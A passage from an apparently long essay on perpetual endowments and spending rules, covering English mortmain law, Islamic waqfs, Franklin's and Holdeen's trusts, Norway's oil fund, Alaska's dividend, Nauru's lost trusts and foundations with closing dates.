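Turnier and Harrison doubt that most families' funds will keep up with the growing number of beneficiaries, but they still think the trusts can reduce a family's taxes. They seem right about ordinary fortunes and returns, though the result depends heavily on the third row. If each descendant has two children, the family grows by about 2.8 percent a year, and a fund that grows faster makes each generation richer than the last.

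Dilution also doesn't ensure that anybody spends the money. In the third row, each descendant's share is tiny compared with the promoter's figure, but the fund has grown fifty-fold and paid out nothing. More descendants may make more requests for money, which could push trustees to spend, but they also make it harder to end the trust by agreement. Sixteen cousins might all sign a document, but after 350 years the youngest generation would have 16,384 members, many of them children. Turnier and Harrison advise founders to write in a power to end the trust without collecting everyone's signature.

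## Religious and charitable endowments meant to last for ever

*Charities and the rule against perpetuities*, published in The Philanthropist, explains that a charitable trust can last without limit. Owners who wanted to control property for ever have therefore often dedicated it to God or the poor. Some of these endowments lasted for centuries, so historians can check whether the wealth reached people and, if it did, whether that was because someone followed the founder's rule or broke it.

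### Why lords lost out when the church gained land

In medieval England, nearly every landowner held land from a lord, who held it from the king or from another lord. The lord often received military service in return, but he also profited from the family's misfortunes. If the landholder died without an heir, the land went back to the lord (escheat). If the heir was a child, the lord became the child's guardian, and if the heir was a girl, he could choose her husband. A landholder who committed a serious crime could forfeit the land. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Mortmain*, Norman lawyers described the ideal landowner as a man who could live, die and have his property confiscated.

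A monastery could not die, leave a child as its heir or commit a crime. An abbey kept its land when its abbot died, so the lord never again received the payments due when a landholder died. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". Church law also restricted sales of church property, so land given to an abbey seldom came back on the market.

Some families gave land to a monastery and took it back as the monastery's tenants, which cut out their old lord. Henry III's version of Magna Carta, issued in the 1220s, banned this trick.

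### What the statutes of 1279 and 1290 forbade

Edward I went further in 1279. His statute, which Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279* reprints in translation, banned anyone from buying, selling, giving or receiving land in a way that brought it into mortmain. The penalty was forfeiture. The landholder's immediate lord had a year to seize the land. If he didn't, the next lord up had six months, and so on up the chain. If every lord failed to act, the king would take the land and grant it to someone in return for services for the defence of the kingdom.

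The statute relied on the lords to enforce it out of self-interest. A gift of land to an abbey was valid until somebody seized it, so the abbey could keep the land if no lord noticed or cared.

The 1290 statute *Quia Emptores* dealt mainly with ordinary land sales. Sellers had been making buyers their own tenants, which deprived the lord above them of his escheats and guardianships. According to the Ames Foundation's *Statutes De Donis and Quia Emptores*, the statute let any free man sell his land, but the buyer took the seller's place and owed the same services to the same lord. An abbey might have claimed that this freedom covered sales to abbeys, so the king added that no land could come into mortmain by any "scheming or contriving".

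### How abbeys got round the law

The king could license a gift that the statute forbade, and from 1280 he often did. French kings had been selling similar licences since the twelfth century, sometimes for a third of the property's value. A monastery could also get a general licence, which let it acquire land up to a fixed yearly value.

Jones (1975), in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*, studied three monasteries in the east of England. Thorney Abbey received a licence in 1314 for land worth £20 a year and did not use it up until 1392. Crowland Abbey took from 1327 to 1398 to use up a licence of the same size. Thorney was also acquiring land illegally, so the slow use of its licence understates its growth. Jones found scores of evasions there before 1348, which made up a sizeable minority of the land it gained. The abbey also used nominees, who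 acquired land in their own names and passed it on later.

Some religious houses used fake lawsuits to acquire land. An abbey would claim that it had always owned a piece of land, the landholder would deliberately put up no defence, and the court would award the land to the abbey. Parliament dealt with this in 1285.

A more lasting device was the "use", in which a landowner transferred land to friends who held it for the benefit of somebody else, such as a monastery. The friends were the legal owners, so the land was not in mortmain, but the monks received the profits. DeVine, in *The Ecclesiastical Contributions to the Development and Enforcement of the English Feoffment to Uses*, traces the arrangement to landholders' wish to escape feudal burdens, including the mortmain ban. In 1391 Parliament extended the ban to land held to the use of religious people, and to purchases by guilds and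 towns, which also outlived their members. But families kept using the device for their own land, and it developed into the modern trust. Thellusson's lawyers and the promoters of dynasty trusts therefore used a tool that landowners had developed partly to get round a law against perpetual ownership.

The statutes' effect on the church's acquisition of land is hard to measure. *The Impact of Mortmain Legislation on the Church* (1982) warns that anyone who counts the licences must make arbitrary choices about what to include, although the broad trends should hold. Gifts of land might have declined anyway, because the economy worsened and donors' religious tastes changed. The church held about a quarter of England's land in 1066 and between 20 and 30 percent in 1436, so its share was large long before the statutes and did not grow indefinitely.

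### How Henry VIII put the land back on the market

Henry VIII took the monasteries' land in the 1530s. Chantries were endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, and in 1545 Parliament gave him their land too, to help pay for his wars against France and Scotland.

*Monks, Gents and Industrialists* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) reports that the closure of the monasteries put about a third of England's farmland on the market. That seems too high, since the same paper gives the entire church's share a century earlier as 20 to 30 percent. But the Crown did sell the land quickly, two-thirds of it by 1547 and most of the rest by 1554.

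Much of the monastic land went to the gentry, landowners below the rank of nobleman. Middling and lesser gentry held about 25 percent of England's land in 1436 and 45 to 50 percent in 1688. Heldring and colleagues compared more than 16,000 parishes and found that parishes where monasteries had earned more in 1535 later had more textile mills, higher wheat yields and more patents for farming inventions. They argue that the sales created a working land market where there had hardly been one. Monks did not choose their sites at random, so better land could explain some of the difference. But the results held when the researchers compared neighbouring parishes and allowed for coal, rivers and earlier tax payments.

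The direct gains went to the buyers. *God and Mammon* finds that groups of people with the same surname as a buyer of monastic land were still richer than others well into the nineteenth century. It also finds that rebellion was more likely where monastic land probably had tenants, who could now face eviction. The confiscation may have made England richer in the long run, but it stopped the monks from praying for the donors' souls, which was why the donors had given the land.

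### What the Act of 1736 added

By the eighteenth century, Parliament was more worried about disinherited families than about lords' lost income. Supporters of a new law feared that clergymen would frighten dying people into giving their land away. In the Act's opening words, reproduced in *The Mortmain Act, 1736* (1969), Parliament complained of gifts by "languishing or dying persons" that cut out their lawful heirs.

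Under the Act, a person could give land to charity only by a formal deed with two witnesses, made at least twelve months before death. The same applied to money meant for buying land. Since a will takes effect at death, nobody could leave land to most charities by will. Donors could still leave cash or shares, as long as the charity did not have to buy land with them. Parliament exempted Oxford and Cambridge.

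The Act changed who could stop a gift. In 1279 an abbey kept the land unless a lord seized it. After 1736 an improper gift had no effect and the heirs kept the land, which gave them a strong reason to enforce the law. A careful donor who gave land early enough could still tie it up for ever.

Parliament replaced the statutes of 1279 and 1736 with a single Act in 1888, and from 1891 it let people leave land to charity by will, usually on condition that the charity sold it. The *Charities Act 1960* ended the law of mortmain in England and Wales. It also removed the mortmain clause from the statute of 1290, according to the official text, *Quia Emptores (1290)* (1991). Northern Ireland followed in December 1960 with the *Mortmain (Repeals) Act (Northern Ireland) 1960*. The Republic of Ireland had already repealed its mortmain laws with the *Mortmain (Repeal of Enactments) Act, 1954*.

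### How a waqf works

Muslim societies developed their own perpetual endowment, the waqf. The founder dedicates the income from his or her property, traditionally land or buildings, to a purpose for ever. A deed names the purpose, the beneficiaries and a caretaker, who collects the rent, pays for repairs and distributes the rest. An Islamic judge supervises the caretaker. Normally, nobody can sell the property, give it away or inherit it.

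Hürrem Sultan, the wife of the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, founded a waqf in Jerusalem in the 1550s. Income from villages, mills, shops and bathhouses paid for a mosque, rooms for travellers and a soup kitchen. The deed provided for about 400 poor people to eat there each day, as well as staff and guests. The kitchen still fed poor people in the late twentieth century, though on a smaller scale and with other sources of money.

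Many waqfs were less charitable. Founders could appoint themselves caretaker, take a salary and name their descendants as beneficiaries. The poor would benefit only when the family died out. Such a family waqf could keep together a fortune that Islamic inheritance law would have divided among many relatives.

### Whether the waqf was too rigid

The economist Timur Kuran explained this mixture of charity and self-interest in "The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law" (2001). Rulers often seized private fortunes, but they hesitated to touch a waqf because it was sacred. Owners therefore gave up the right to sell their property in return for its safety from seizure, and society received fountains, schools and hospitals that the ruler did not have to pay for.

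Kuran argued that this bargain worked well at first but later became a handicap. The caretaker had to follow the deed, so a waqf for a caravan inn could not be turned into one for a railway station when people stopped travelling by camel. Unlike a European corporation, a waqf also had no legal personality and could not rewrite its own rules. Two small waqfs could generally share the cost of a larger hospital only if their deeds allowed it. A growing share of the region's wealth was stuck in uses that the waqfs' founders had chosen centuries earlier.

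Critics reply that judges and caretakers had more freedom than the deeds suggest. A caretaker could ask a judge to let the waqf exchange a ruined or unprofitable building for a better one, or for cash to buy one. Under an arrangement called double rent, a tenant paid a large sum at the start, which the caretaker used to rebuild the property, and then a small rent each year. The tenant's children could inherit the lease. Ottoman jurists also allowed founders to endow cash, which caretakers lent at interest, although other jurists considered this a clear breach of Islamic law.

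The historian Miriam Hoexter found such methods in regular use in Ottoman Algiers. Her article "Adaptation to Changing Circumstances" (1997) describes how the managers of a large waqf for the poor of Mecca and Medina used exchanges and perpetual leases to keep its buildings productive. This is good evidence that managers did not simply obey the deed and let waqf property decay.

Kuran accepts that adjustments happened but thinks they were slow and expensive, because each one required a judge's cooperation and sometimes a bribe. Exchanges were also easy to abuse. The historian al-Maqrizi complained that a powerful official in fifteenth-century Cairo repeatedly got witnesses to declare a sound building dangerous, and a friendly judge then let him take it in exchange for something worse.

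Hoexter's evidence is strongest on changes to a waqf's assets, while Kuran's argument is strongest on its purpose. Swapping an old shop for a new one raises the rent, but the rent still has to pay for the caravan inn. Neither side has measured how often judges across the region let a waqf change its purpose, and that measurement would settle the dispute.

### How much waqfs owned and how states took them over

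Kuran reports an estimate that the Ottoman Empire's roughly 20,000 waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue at the end of the eighteenth century. He also cites a figure of three-quarters for the waqfs' share of Turkey's arable land in 1923. The Ottoman state formally owned most farmland, so this figure may include land whose taxes went to waqfs but which the waqfs did not own. For the same period, Kuran puts their share of cultivated land at one-eighth in Egypt and one-seventh in Iran.

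Property on this scale attracted governments that needed money. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II set up a central office that gradually took over the income of the empire's major waqfs. The office was supposed to pay for the founders' purposes and keep only the surplus, but the treasury took a large share, and many mosques and schools fell into disrepair. Greece seized waqf land soon after it won independence. French officials in Algeria brought waqfs under state control from 1830 and later allowed settlers to buy the land.

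Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952 and divided the property among the beneficiaries, who could then sell it. The next year it let a government ministry redirect the income of charitable waqfs to other causes, whatever the founder had written. Kuran's theory helps to explain why seizure came so late. Waqfs were safe while rulers feared the religious consequences of interfering with them, and modernising governments were less afraid of those consequences.

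### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

In 1785 the French writer Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour published, as a joke, the will of an imaginary man who left five sums of 100 livres to grow for 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 years. At 5 percent interest, the last would reach about 3.9 trillion livres. Benjamin Franklin liked the idea and used a shorter version for his own plan.

When Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 percent to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship, and the borrowers would repay it over ten years. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another hundred years. That would produce £4,061,000, of which the city would get £1,061,000 and the state £3 million.

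Franklin accepted a smaller final sum so that some of the money would be spent earlier. He ordered each city to spend £100,000 halfway through, although by his own arithmetic this would leave its fund about £13 million smaller at the end. If the cities had spent nothing until then, each fund would have reached about £17.3 million at 5 percent.

| | Franklin's forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
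| Start | £1,000 (about $4,400) | about $4,400 | about $4,400 |
| After 100 years | £131,000 (about $580,000) | about $391,000 | about $90,000 |
| After 200 years | £4,061,000 (about $18 million) | about $4.5 million | about $2 million |

The loans were the weak part of the plan. Some borrowers defaulted, and as factories replaced workshops, fewer young men served the apprenticeship Franklin had required. Boston's managers instead put much of the money into an insurance company that paid steady interest. Philadelphia kept more closely to the loans and ended the first century with less than a quarter as much as Boston.

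Boston argued for years over how to spend its first payment, then used it, along with a matching gift from Andrew Carnegie, to build a trade school that opened in 1908. Philadelphia's first payment went to the Franklin Institute, a scientific society that later opened a museum. Some of Franklin's descendants had tried to claim the Philadelphia fund, but the courts ruled against them.

Boston kept back about $93,000 in the 1890s for the trust's second century. The money grew roughly 49-fold by 1990, but prices rose about 15-fold, so it could buy only about three times as much as before. In 1958 the city and the state agreed to give up their shares early so that the school could have them, but the highest court in Massachusetts refused in 1960 to let the trust end before Franklin's date.

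Both funds came due in 1990. Philadelphia used its share, about $520,000, to fund scholarships for young people learning a trade, and Pennsylvania gave its share to the Franklin Institute and local community foundations. Boston's money went to the trade school after several more years of dispute.

### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer and businessman who admired Franklin's scheme, thought its two-century term too short. From the 1930s he put about $2.8 million into a series of trusts, some meant to last 500 years and others 1,000. The trustees were to reinvest most of the income. At the end, the fortune would go to the state of Pennsylvania, which Holdeen hoped could then abolish taxes. Until then, a small part of the income would go to the Unitarian church, in some cases to help mothers and children in India.

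If all $2.8 million had earned 4 percent a year and the trustees had spent nothing, it would have reached about $920 trillion after 500 years, nearly twice the $500 trillion that the earlier examples used for all the world's wealth. After another 500 years it would be more than 300 million times larger. No investment can keep growing at that rate, because a fund that owns nearly everything cannot grow faster than the economy. But lawyers could not tell a court at what size the growth would stop, and even the prospect of one trust owning most of Pennsylvania was alarming.

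After Holdeen died in 1967, the Unitarian Universalist Association challenged his order to reinvest the trusts' income. Pennsylvania's courts held that a charity may accumulate income for a reasonable time, but that doing so for centuries was unreasonable and against public policy. The state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1979. The trusts survived, but their income went to the Association each year instead of being reinvested. Since 1984 the Association has used part of it to support groups in India that work with women, labourers and other poor people.

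The court therefore blocked Holdeen's plan but carried out one of his wishes. If his trustees had followed all his instructions, almost nobody alive today would have received anything, and Pennsylvania's taxpayers would not have benefited until after 2400.

### How living people regain control

Holdeen's case was unusual because the court objected to the waiting itself. Courts more often intervene because a charity's purpose no longer works, under a doctrine called *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Trustees or the state's attorney general ask a court to change the purpose, and if the judge agrees that the original has failed, the judge chooses one close to it. Tait's *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving* describes the modern American test, under which the original purpose must have become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful.

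American judges have traditionally used this power sparingly. One reason is its history in England, where the king could also redirect gifts and did not have to stay close to the donor's wishes. In *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), a man left £1,200 for the study of Jewish law. The court held the purpose unlawful because it promoted a religion other than Christianity, and most of the money went to teaching Christianity to children at the Foundling Hospital in London.

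The word "wasteful" is a recent addition. Beryl Buck, a widow in California, left oil shares to help people in Marin County, one of the richest counties in America. The shares were worth around $10 million when she died in 1975, and within ten years the fund grew to more than $300 million. The foundation managing it asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a judge refused because the money could still be spent in Marin, even if it would do more good elsewhere. Tait supports the newer test and would reduce donors' control further as time passes. Other scholars whom Tait cites think the test already gives too much weight to the public interest.

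A judge can sometimes avoid the doctrine by reinterpreting the donor's words. Philanthropy Roundtable's *You Can't Take It With You* describes a Massachusetts trust that helped "young men" to study law. Female students sued, and the state's highest court read the phrase as including women. The law professor Charles Rounds, its author, considers this a notorious case of politics overriding a donor. He also offers the usual defence that endowments supply capital to the rest of the economy. They do, but Holdeen's trusts would also do so in their 999th year, before anyone had received the tax cut.

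| Method | Who decides | What sets it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the purpose | A court, at the request of trustees or the attorney general | The purpose is unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful | A fund can wait for centuries with a perfectly good purpose |
| Exchanging assets | The caretaker, with a judge's approval | A property is ruined or earns too little | Insiders can take good property cheaply |
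| Cancelling an order to accumulate | A court, usually after a beneficiary sues | The period is unreasonably long | Somebody must have a reason to sue |
| Confiscation | The ruler or legislature | The state needs money or wants to weaken the institution | The state chooses who benefits |

### Whether the founder's rule or its breach delivered the money

| Endowment | Who benefited | What delivered the benefit |
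|---|---|---|
| English monasteries | Monks and some of the poor, then the Crown and the buyers of the land | The donors' rules until the 1530s, then confiscation |
| Hürrem Sultan's kitchen | The poor, travellers and staff | The founder's rule |
| Waqfs under state control | Governments, and people who used the services they still funded | Mostly breach |
| Franklin's funds | Young tradesmen, then students and museum visitors | Franklin's dates, with help in Boston from managers who neglected the loans |
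| Holdeen's trusts | The Unitarian Universalist Association and poor people in India | A court that cancelled the wait |

The founders' rules worked best when they required continual spending. Hürrem Sultan's caretaker could not save the soup for a later generation, and people would have complained at once if they had found the kitchen closed. The monks had to say their prayers every day. These endowments kept their land for ever but spent the income, so neither is an example of endless accumulation.

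Breaking the rules released much more wealth at once, but it often went to people other than the intended beneficiaries. Henry VIII's sales benefited buyers who had no connection with the donors' purposes, and the Ottoman treasury took money meant for schools. The outcome was closer to the founder's wishes in Holdeen's case because his trusts already named a recipient who could take the income immediately, so the court only had to bring the payments forward.

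Franklin's funds are the only ones here that saved for generations and then paid out under the founder's own plan. He had set dates for the payouts and named cities and states that would still exist to claim the money. But neither fund came close to his forecast, and Boston's did as well as it did partly because its managers stopped looking for apprentices to lend to.

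## Rules that fix how much a fund spends and when it closes

Benjamin Franklin gave his trustees two dates for spending. Managers of many later funds instead follow a payout rule, which fixes the share of the fund they must or may spend each year. They then spend some money every year from the first, so the owner doesn't have to look for the best date to start spending, which may not exist.

### What a yearly share does

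If a fund earns a return of r a year and its managers spend a share s of the fund each year, the fund grows at r − s a year.

| Return | Share of the fund spent each year | Part of the return spent | Time for the fund to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 60% | 35 years |
| 5% | 5% | all of it | never |
| 50% | 5% | a tenth | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 25% | half | 2.8 years |

These figures treat returns and spending as continuous.

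If the woman with $1 million tells her AI system to spend 5 percent of the fund every year, it will spend half of her original fortune, in present value, in about 14 years, whatever the return. A fixed share therefore prevents permanent deferral as long as the system keeps to it. But 5 percent may be far too slow, since under the saving formula she should spend 25 percent a year at a 50 percent return if δ = 0 and η = 2.

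She could instead spend whatever the fund earns above inflation. At a 50 percent return, she could spend $500,000 a year forever while the fund stays at $1 million. Under the 5 percent rule, she would start with only $50,000 a year, but she would pass $500,000 after about five years and reach about $400 million a year by year twenty.

A high fixed share is dangerous if returns fall. If she chose 25 percent and the return then dropped to 5 percent, the fund would lose half its value in three and a half years. Tying the share to the expected return is safer.

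### Norway's 3 percent

Norway does this with its oil money. The state puts all its net petroleum income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which held 22.014 trillion kroner (more than $2 trillion) on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner for each Norwegian.

*The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, a summary by the finance ministry, describes the rule that has guided withdrawals since 2001. Over time, transfers to the government's budget should follow the fund's expected real return (its return above inflation), first estimated at 4 percent. The government proposed cutting the estimate to 3 percent in February 2017, in *Increased equity share in the Government Pension Fund Global*, and the lower figure took effect that spring. At the fund's present size, 4 percent would be about 880 billion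 kroner a year and 3 percent about 660 billion.

Spending has stayed below the limit. It came to 2.6 percent of the fund in 2025 and should reach 2.7 percent, or 579 billion kroner, in 2026, according to the ministry's *The Revised National Budget* (2026). For 2027 the government proposed 608.4 billion, again 2.7 percent, as the engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reported in *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal in late November added 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

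These official figures leave out the effects of the business cycle and unusual tax receipts, so they differ from the cash that leaves the fund. In *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the ministry expected to transfer 452 billion kroner out of the fund in 2026, about 2.2 percent of its value, and to pay in 521 billion from oil and gas. The state would still add more than it took out, even before investment returns.

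The fund earned 2,362 billion kroner in 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Annual report 2025*, more than four times what the government spent from it. It returned 9.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the manager's *Positive return on the fund's investments*. When returns beat the forecast like this, the surplus stays in the fund, and later governments can spend 3 percent of a larger sum.

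Norwegians alive today still get a great deal of the money. Withdrawals now pay for 27 percent of public spending, up from 3 percent in 2001, according to the OECD's *Norway maintaining the edge* (2026).

### How the rule held in crises

In 2025 the fund's value fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February to just under 18,000 billion in April, then recovered. If the rule had required the government to spend exactly 3 percent of the current value, its yearly allowance would have fallen by about 60 billion kroner in two months. The rule therefore lets governments spread such adjustments over several years and spend more in a recession. To leave room for this, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance estimates that they should spend 2.7 percent in normal times, so that spending averages 3 percent over time.

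The government used this freedom in the pandemic, spending more than 3 percent of the fund in 2020 and returning below that level within a few years. Blöchliger and Jin, who survey Norway's economy for the OECD, cite the pandemic as evidence that the rule is flexible enough for exceptional circumstances. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Enhancing Norway's Fiscal Framework*, Vargas (2025) also credits the rule with helping governments stabilise the economy through severe shocks.

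Norway has not yet faced the hardest case, a large and lasting fall in the fund. The fund lost 1,637 billion kroner on its investments in 2022, but gas prices were very high that year and the state paid in a record amount. Blöchliger and Jin expect that if a large fall lasted, the government would have to tighten its budget considerably and the economy would shrink.

Vargas is also concerned that spending rises automatically with the fund. The part of the budget that non-oil revenue does not cover was on course to reach about 13 percent of the non-oil economy in 2025, nearly three times its level in 2010. The IMF and the OECD suggest adding a plan that limits how fast spending can grow. Governments could instead lower the 3 percent in booms and raise it in slumps, but Vargas thinks frequent changes would make the rule less simple and less credible. An expert commission told the Norwegian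 Government in 2015 that the rule was simple and easy to communicate, which is an advantage when voters have to defend it.

### Alaska's yearly cheque

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature cannot spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but it can spend the accumulated earnings by an ordinary vote. Since 1982 the state has used some of those earnings to pay nearly every resident a yearly cash dividend. Norwegians receive their share of their country's oil fund mainly as public services and lower taxes.

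The dividend has made the fund popular. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it should use some of the earnings to pay for government, and 83 percent said no. But Alaska had no state income tax and depended heavily on oil revenue. When that revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, even though a formula in state law sets its size.

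In 2018 the legislature limited how much can be drawn from the fund each year. The limit is now 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. The legislature did not settle how to divide the money between dividends and public services, and politicians have fought over that ever since. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the old formula, which is still in the law, would have given each resident more than $3,000.

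The dividend gives voters a reason to protect the fund from politicians, but also a reason to support whoever promises the biggest cheque. So far, because the total draw is limited, people have mostly argued over who gets the money rather than how much of the fund to spend.

### How Nauru lost its fund

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, grew rich from phosphate for fertiliser. After independence in 1968, it saved part of the royalties in trusts to support the islanders once the phosphate ran out. By common estimates, the trusts held more than A$1 billion around 1990.

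Most of the money was gone by the early 2000s. Governments borrowed against the trusts to cover their deficits, while the trusts lost money through bad property deals, fraud and an investment in a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. In 2004 receivers acting for a creditor took over Nauru's properties in Australia.

Nauru had a purpose for the money and a rough date for spending it, but no effective limit on borrowing, and few outsiders could check the accounts or refuse a withdrawal. A payout rule that ignores borrowing can fail, because managers can obey a 3 percent spending limit while using up the fund by borrowing another 10 percent against it. In 2015 Nauru set up a new trust fund and gave Australia and other donors seats on the committee that runs it. Nauru cannot draw on this fund until 2033.

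### Who can change the rules

| Fund | Rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's | Spend about 3% a year over time | Parliament, by an ordinary vote |
| Alaska's principal | Spend nothing | Two-thirds of both houses, then the voters |
| Alaska's earnings | Spend up to 5% of the fund's average value | The legislature and governor, by ordinary law |
| Nauru's old trusts | Save until the phosphate runs out | In practice, the government |
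| American private foundations | Spend at least 5% a year | Congress |

Norway has the weakest legal protection of the three places but arguably the most restraint. Money can leave its fund only if parliament votes for it. The 3 percent limit is a guideline, not part of the law that governs the fund, so a majority could vote to spend 10 percent next year. The only change to the limit so far has been to lower it.

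The ministry publishes the percentage with every budget, which probably helps restrain spending because opponents and journalists can easily check it. The fund also pays for over a quarter of the services voters use now, which probably makes it easier for them to accept saving the rest of the money. This restraint could weaken, since Vargas reports growing calls to spend more of the returns on climate, welfare and infrastructure. A private owner has no parliamentary opposition to check the figures, so she would have to appoint someone to do it.

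### The 5 percent floor for American foundations

Norway and Alaska limit spending from their funds, while the United States sets a minimum for private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one family or company. Representative Wright Patman investigated these foundations from 1961 and accused rich families of using them to avoid tax and keep control of businesses while giving little away. Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which required a foundation to pay out all its income or a minimum share of its assets, whichever was larger. Congress fixed the share at 5 percent in 1976 and dropped the income requirement in 1981.

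Dropping that test would matter a great deal in an AI boom. If a foundation received interest and dividends worth 50 percent of its assets in a year, the 1969 rule would have required it to pay out all of that income, whereas today it could keep nine-tenths. The old test was not a complete answer either, because foundations could have avoided it by owning shares that rise in value without paying dividends.

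Today a foundation must pay out 5 percent of the average value of its investments over the year, and has until the end of the next year to do so. If it falls short, it owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, rising to 100 percent if it still doesn't pay. Grants, charitable loans and the reasonable costs of running the charitable work all count towards the 5 percent. A foundation that gives more than it must can carry the extra forward for five years.

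A foundation can also give to a donor-advised fund, which has no minimum payout of its own. The grant counts as spent even if no working charity receives the money for decades. Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill in 2021 to discourage such delays, but Congress did not pass it.

Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent, which would make the 5 percent minimum "close to meaningless" unless Congress raised it. They are concerned with how large foundations could grow relative to other owners. If other owners earned 50 percent a year and spent 25 percent, a foundation that earned the same return but spent 5 percent would double in relative size every three and a half years. Trammell and Patel therefore expect a growing share of income to go to charitable trusts that commit to spending slowly.

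They are right about concentration, but the spending floor would still help the people a foundation exists to serve. The foundation's grants would double every year and a half along with the fund. Recipients would get far less than the foundation could afford, but they would not have to wait for ever.

### A minimum for individuals

Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could require individuals to spend a minimum share too, either every year or, by capping what they can leave to heirs, over a lifetime. This would prevent the wealth of people who like to save from outgrowing everyone else's. If the government confiscates any shortfall, the rule works like a 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level. For example, if the minimum is 20 percent a year and someone with $100 million spends $12 million, the government would take the other $8 million. Trammell and Patel call this somewhat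 ham-fisted, but they think it could help that the rule is simple and that politicians need not call it a tax.

The main drawback is slower growth. In an economy that grows by accumulating capital, less saving means a permanently lower growth rate. If everyone earns 50 percent and spends 5 percent, their wealth grows at 45 percent a year. If a law makes them all spend 20 percent, it grows at 30 percent, and after ten years they have less than a quarter of what they would have had.

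The rule would also slow down people who are saving for something large. With a 30 percent return and steady land prices, a 20 percent minimum would make the woman wait about 32 years for her $25 million nature reserve instead of eleven, and she would have to find other things to buy in the meantime. Trammell and Patel point out that people might also "spend" on research and development or other investments.

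Trammell and Patel also consider the opposite rule, a maximum spending rate. A government that did not redistribute wealth in other ways might need one to stop poorer people from using up assets that their heirs could not earn back.

A spending minimum for individuals seems better suited to limiting inequality than to ensuring that saved money serves its purpose, because an owner could meet it by spending on parties and yachts without ever buying the reserve.

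### Foundations that chose to close

A closing date makes managers spend the capital as well as the income. Wooster (1998), in *Should Foundations Live Forever?*, reports that the businessman George Peabody put a fifty-year limit on the foundation he created in 1867. When the founders of the Rockefeller Foundation asked Congress for a charter, the editor Edward Devine objected to a permanent endowment. He doubted that people would always need the kind of help that a small board, which chose its own successors, thought good for them. The founders then offered to start spending the capital after fifty years and dissolve the foundation after a hundred. Congress still refused, so in 1913 they got a charter with no limit from New York State.

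Other donors left the choice to their trustees. Simon Guggenheim allowed the trustees of his 1925 foundation to spend its capital in an emergency, but told them he hoped they would always keep it intact. A century later, the foundation still has an endowment. Permission to spend is unlikely to have much effect when the founder has also asked the trustees not to use it.

Julius Rosenwald, who built up the retailer Sears, Roebuck, wrote in 1930 that it was "wasteful to tie up money in perpetual trusts" (reprinted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*). He had already told the trustees of his own fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and they closed the fund in 1948, nine years early. The fund is best known for helping to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. Much of its wealth was in Sears shares,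 so the crash of 1929 forced it to cut back sharply.

Chuck Feeney, who made a fortune from duty-free shops, gave nearly all of it to the Atlantic Philanthropies, which he founded in 1982. In 2002 the board decided to spend everything. The foundation gave away about $8 billion, made its last grants in 2016, and closed in 2020, while Feeney was still alive.

The Gates Foundation is now attempting this on a much larger scale. It had planned to close twenty years after its founders' deaths, but in May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would instead close on 31 December 2045. It plans to spend more than $200 billion by then, about twice what it spent in its first twenty-five years. The closing date no longer depends on how long the founders live.

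### What a closing date changes

The table shows how much a $1 million fund can spend each year if it spends the same amount every year until it closes.

| Closing date | 5% return | 50% return |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| After 50 years | $54,800 | $500,000 |
| After 20 years | $80,200 | $500,200 |
| After 10 years | $129,500 | $508,800 |

At ordinary returns, a fund that closes within twenty years can spend 60 percent more each year than a permanent fund can. At a 50 percent return, closing makes almost no difference, because using up the capital adds very little to what the fund earns. A closing date still matters if managers would otherwise hold back the income. But with only a date to meet, they could spend nothing for nineteen years and then have to spend $3.3 billion in the twentieth, so the date works better combined with a required share to spend each year.

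The evidence on how closing dates affect managers is thin. Most of it comes from interviews and histories of foundations that chose to close, whose founders were probably unusual to begin with. People who worked at these foundations often describe feeling more urgency. They also report that good staff leave before the end and that some charities struggle to replace the grants they lose.

The Aaron Diamond Foundation in New York decided in the 1980s to spend everything within about ten years, and it put much of its money into AIDS research during the worst of the epidemic. The research centre it funded helped develop the drug combinations that transformed treatment in 1996, the year the foundation closed. A permanent foundation could have made the same grants, but it would have had less reason to spend so much so soon.

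The economists Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder found that Rosenwald's schools accounted for a sizeable part of the educational gains of Black children in the rural South. This is strong evidence that the schools worked, but weaker evidence that closing dates help, because Rosenwald had been paying for schools for years before he set one.

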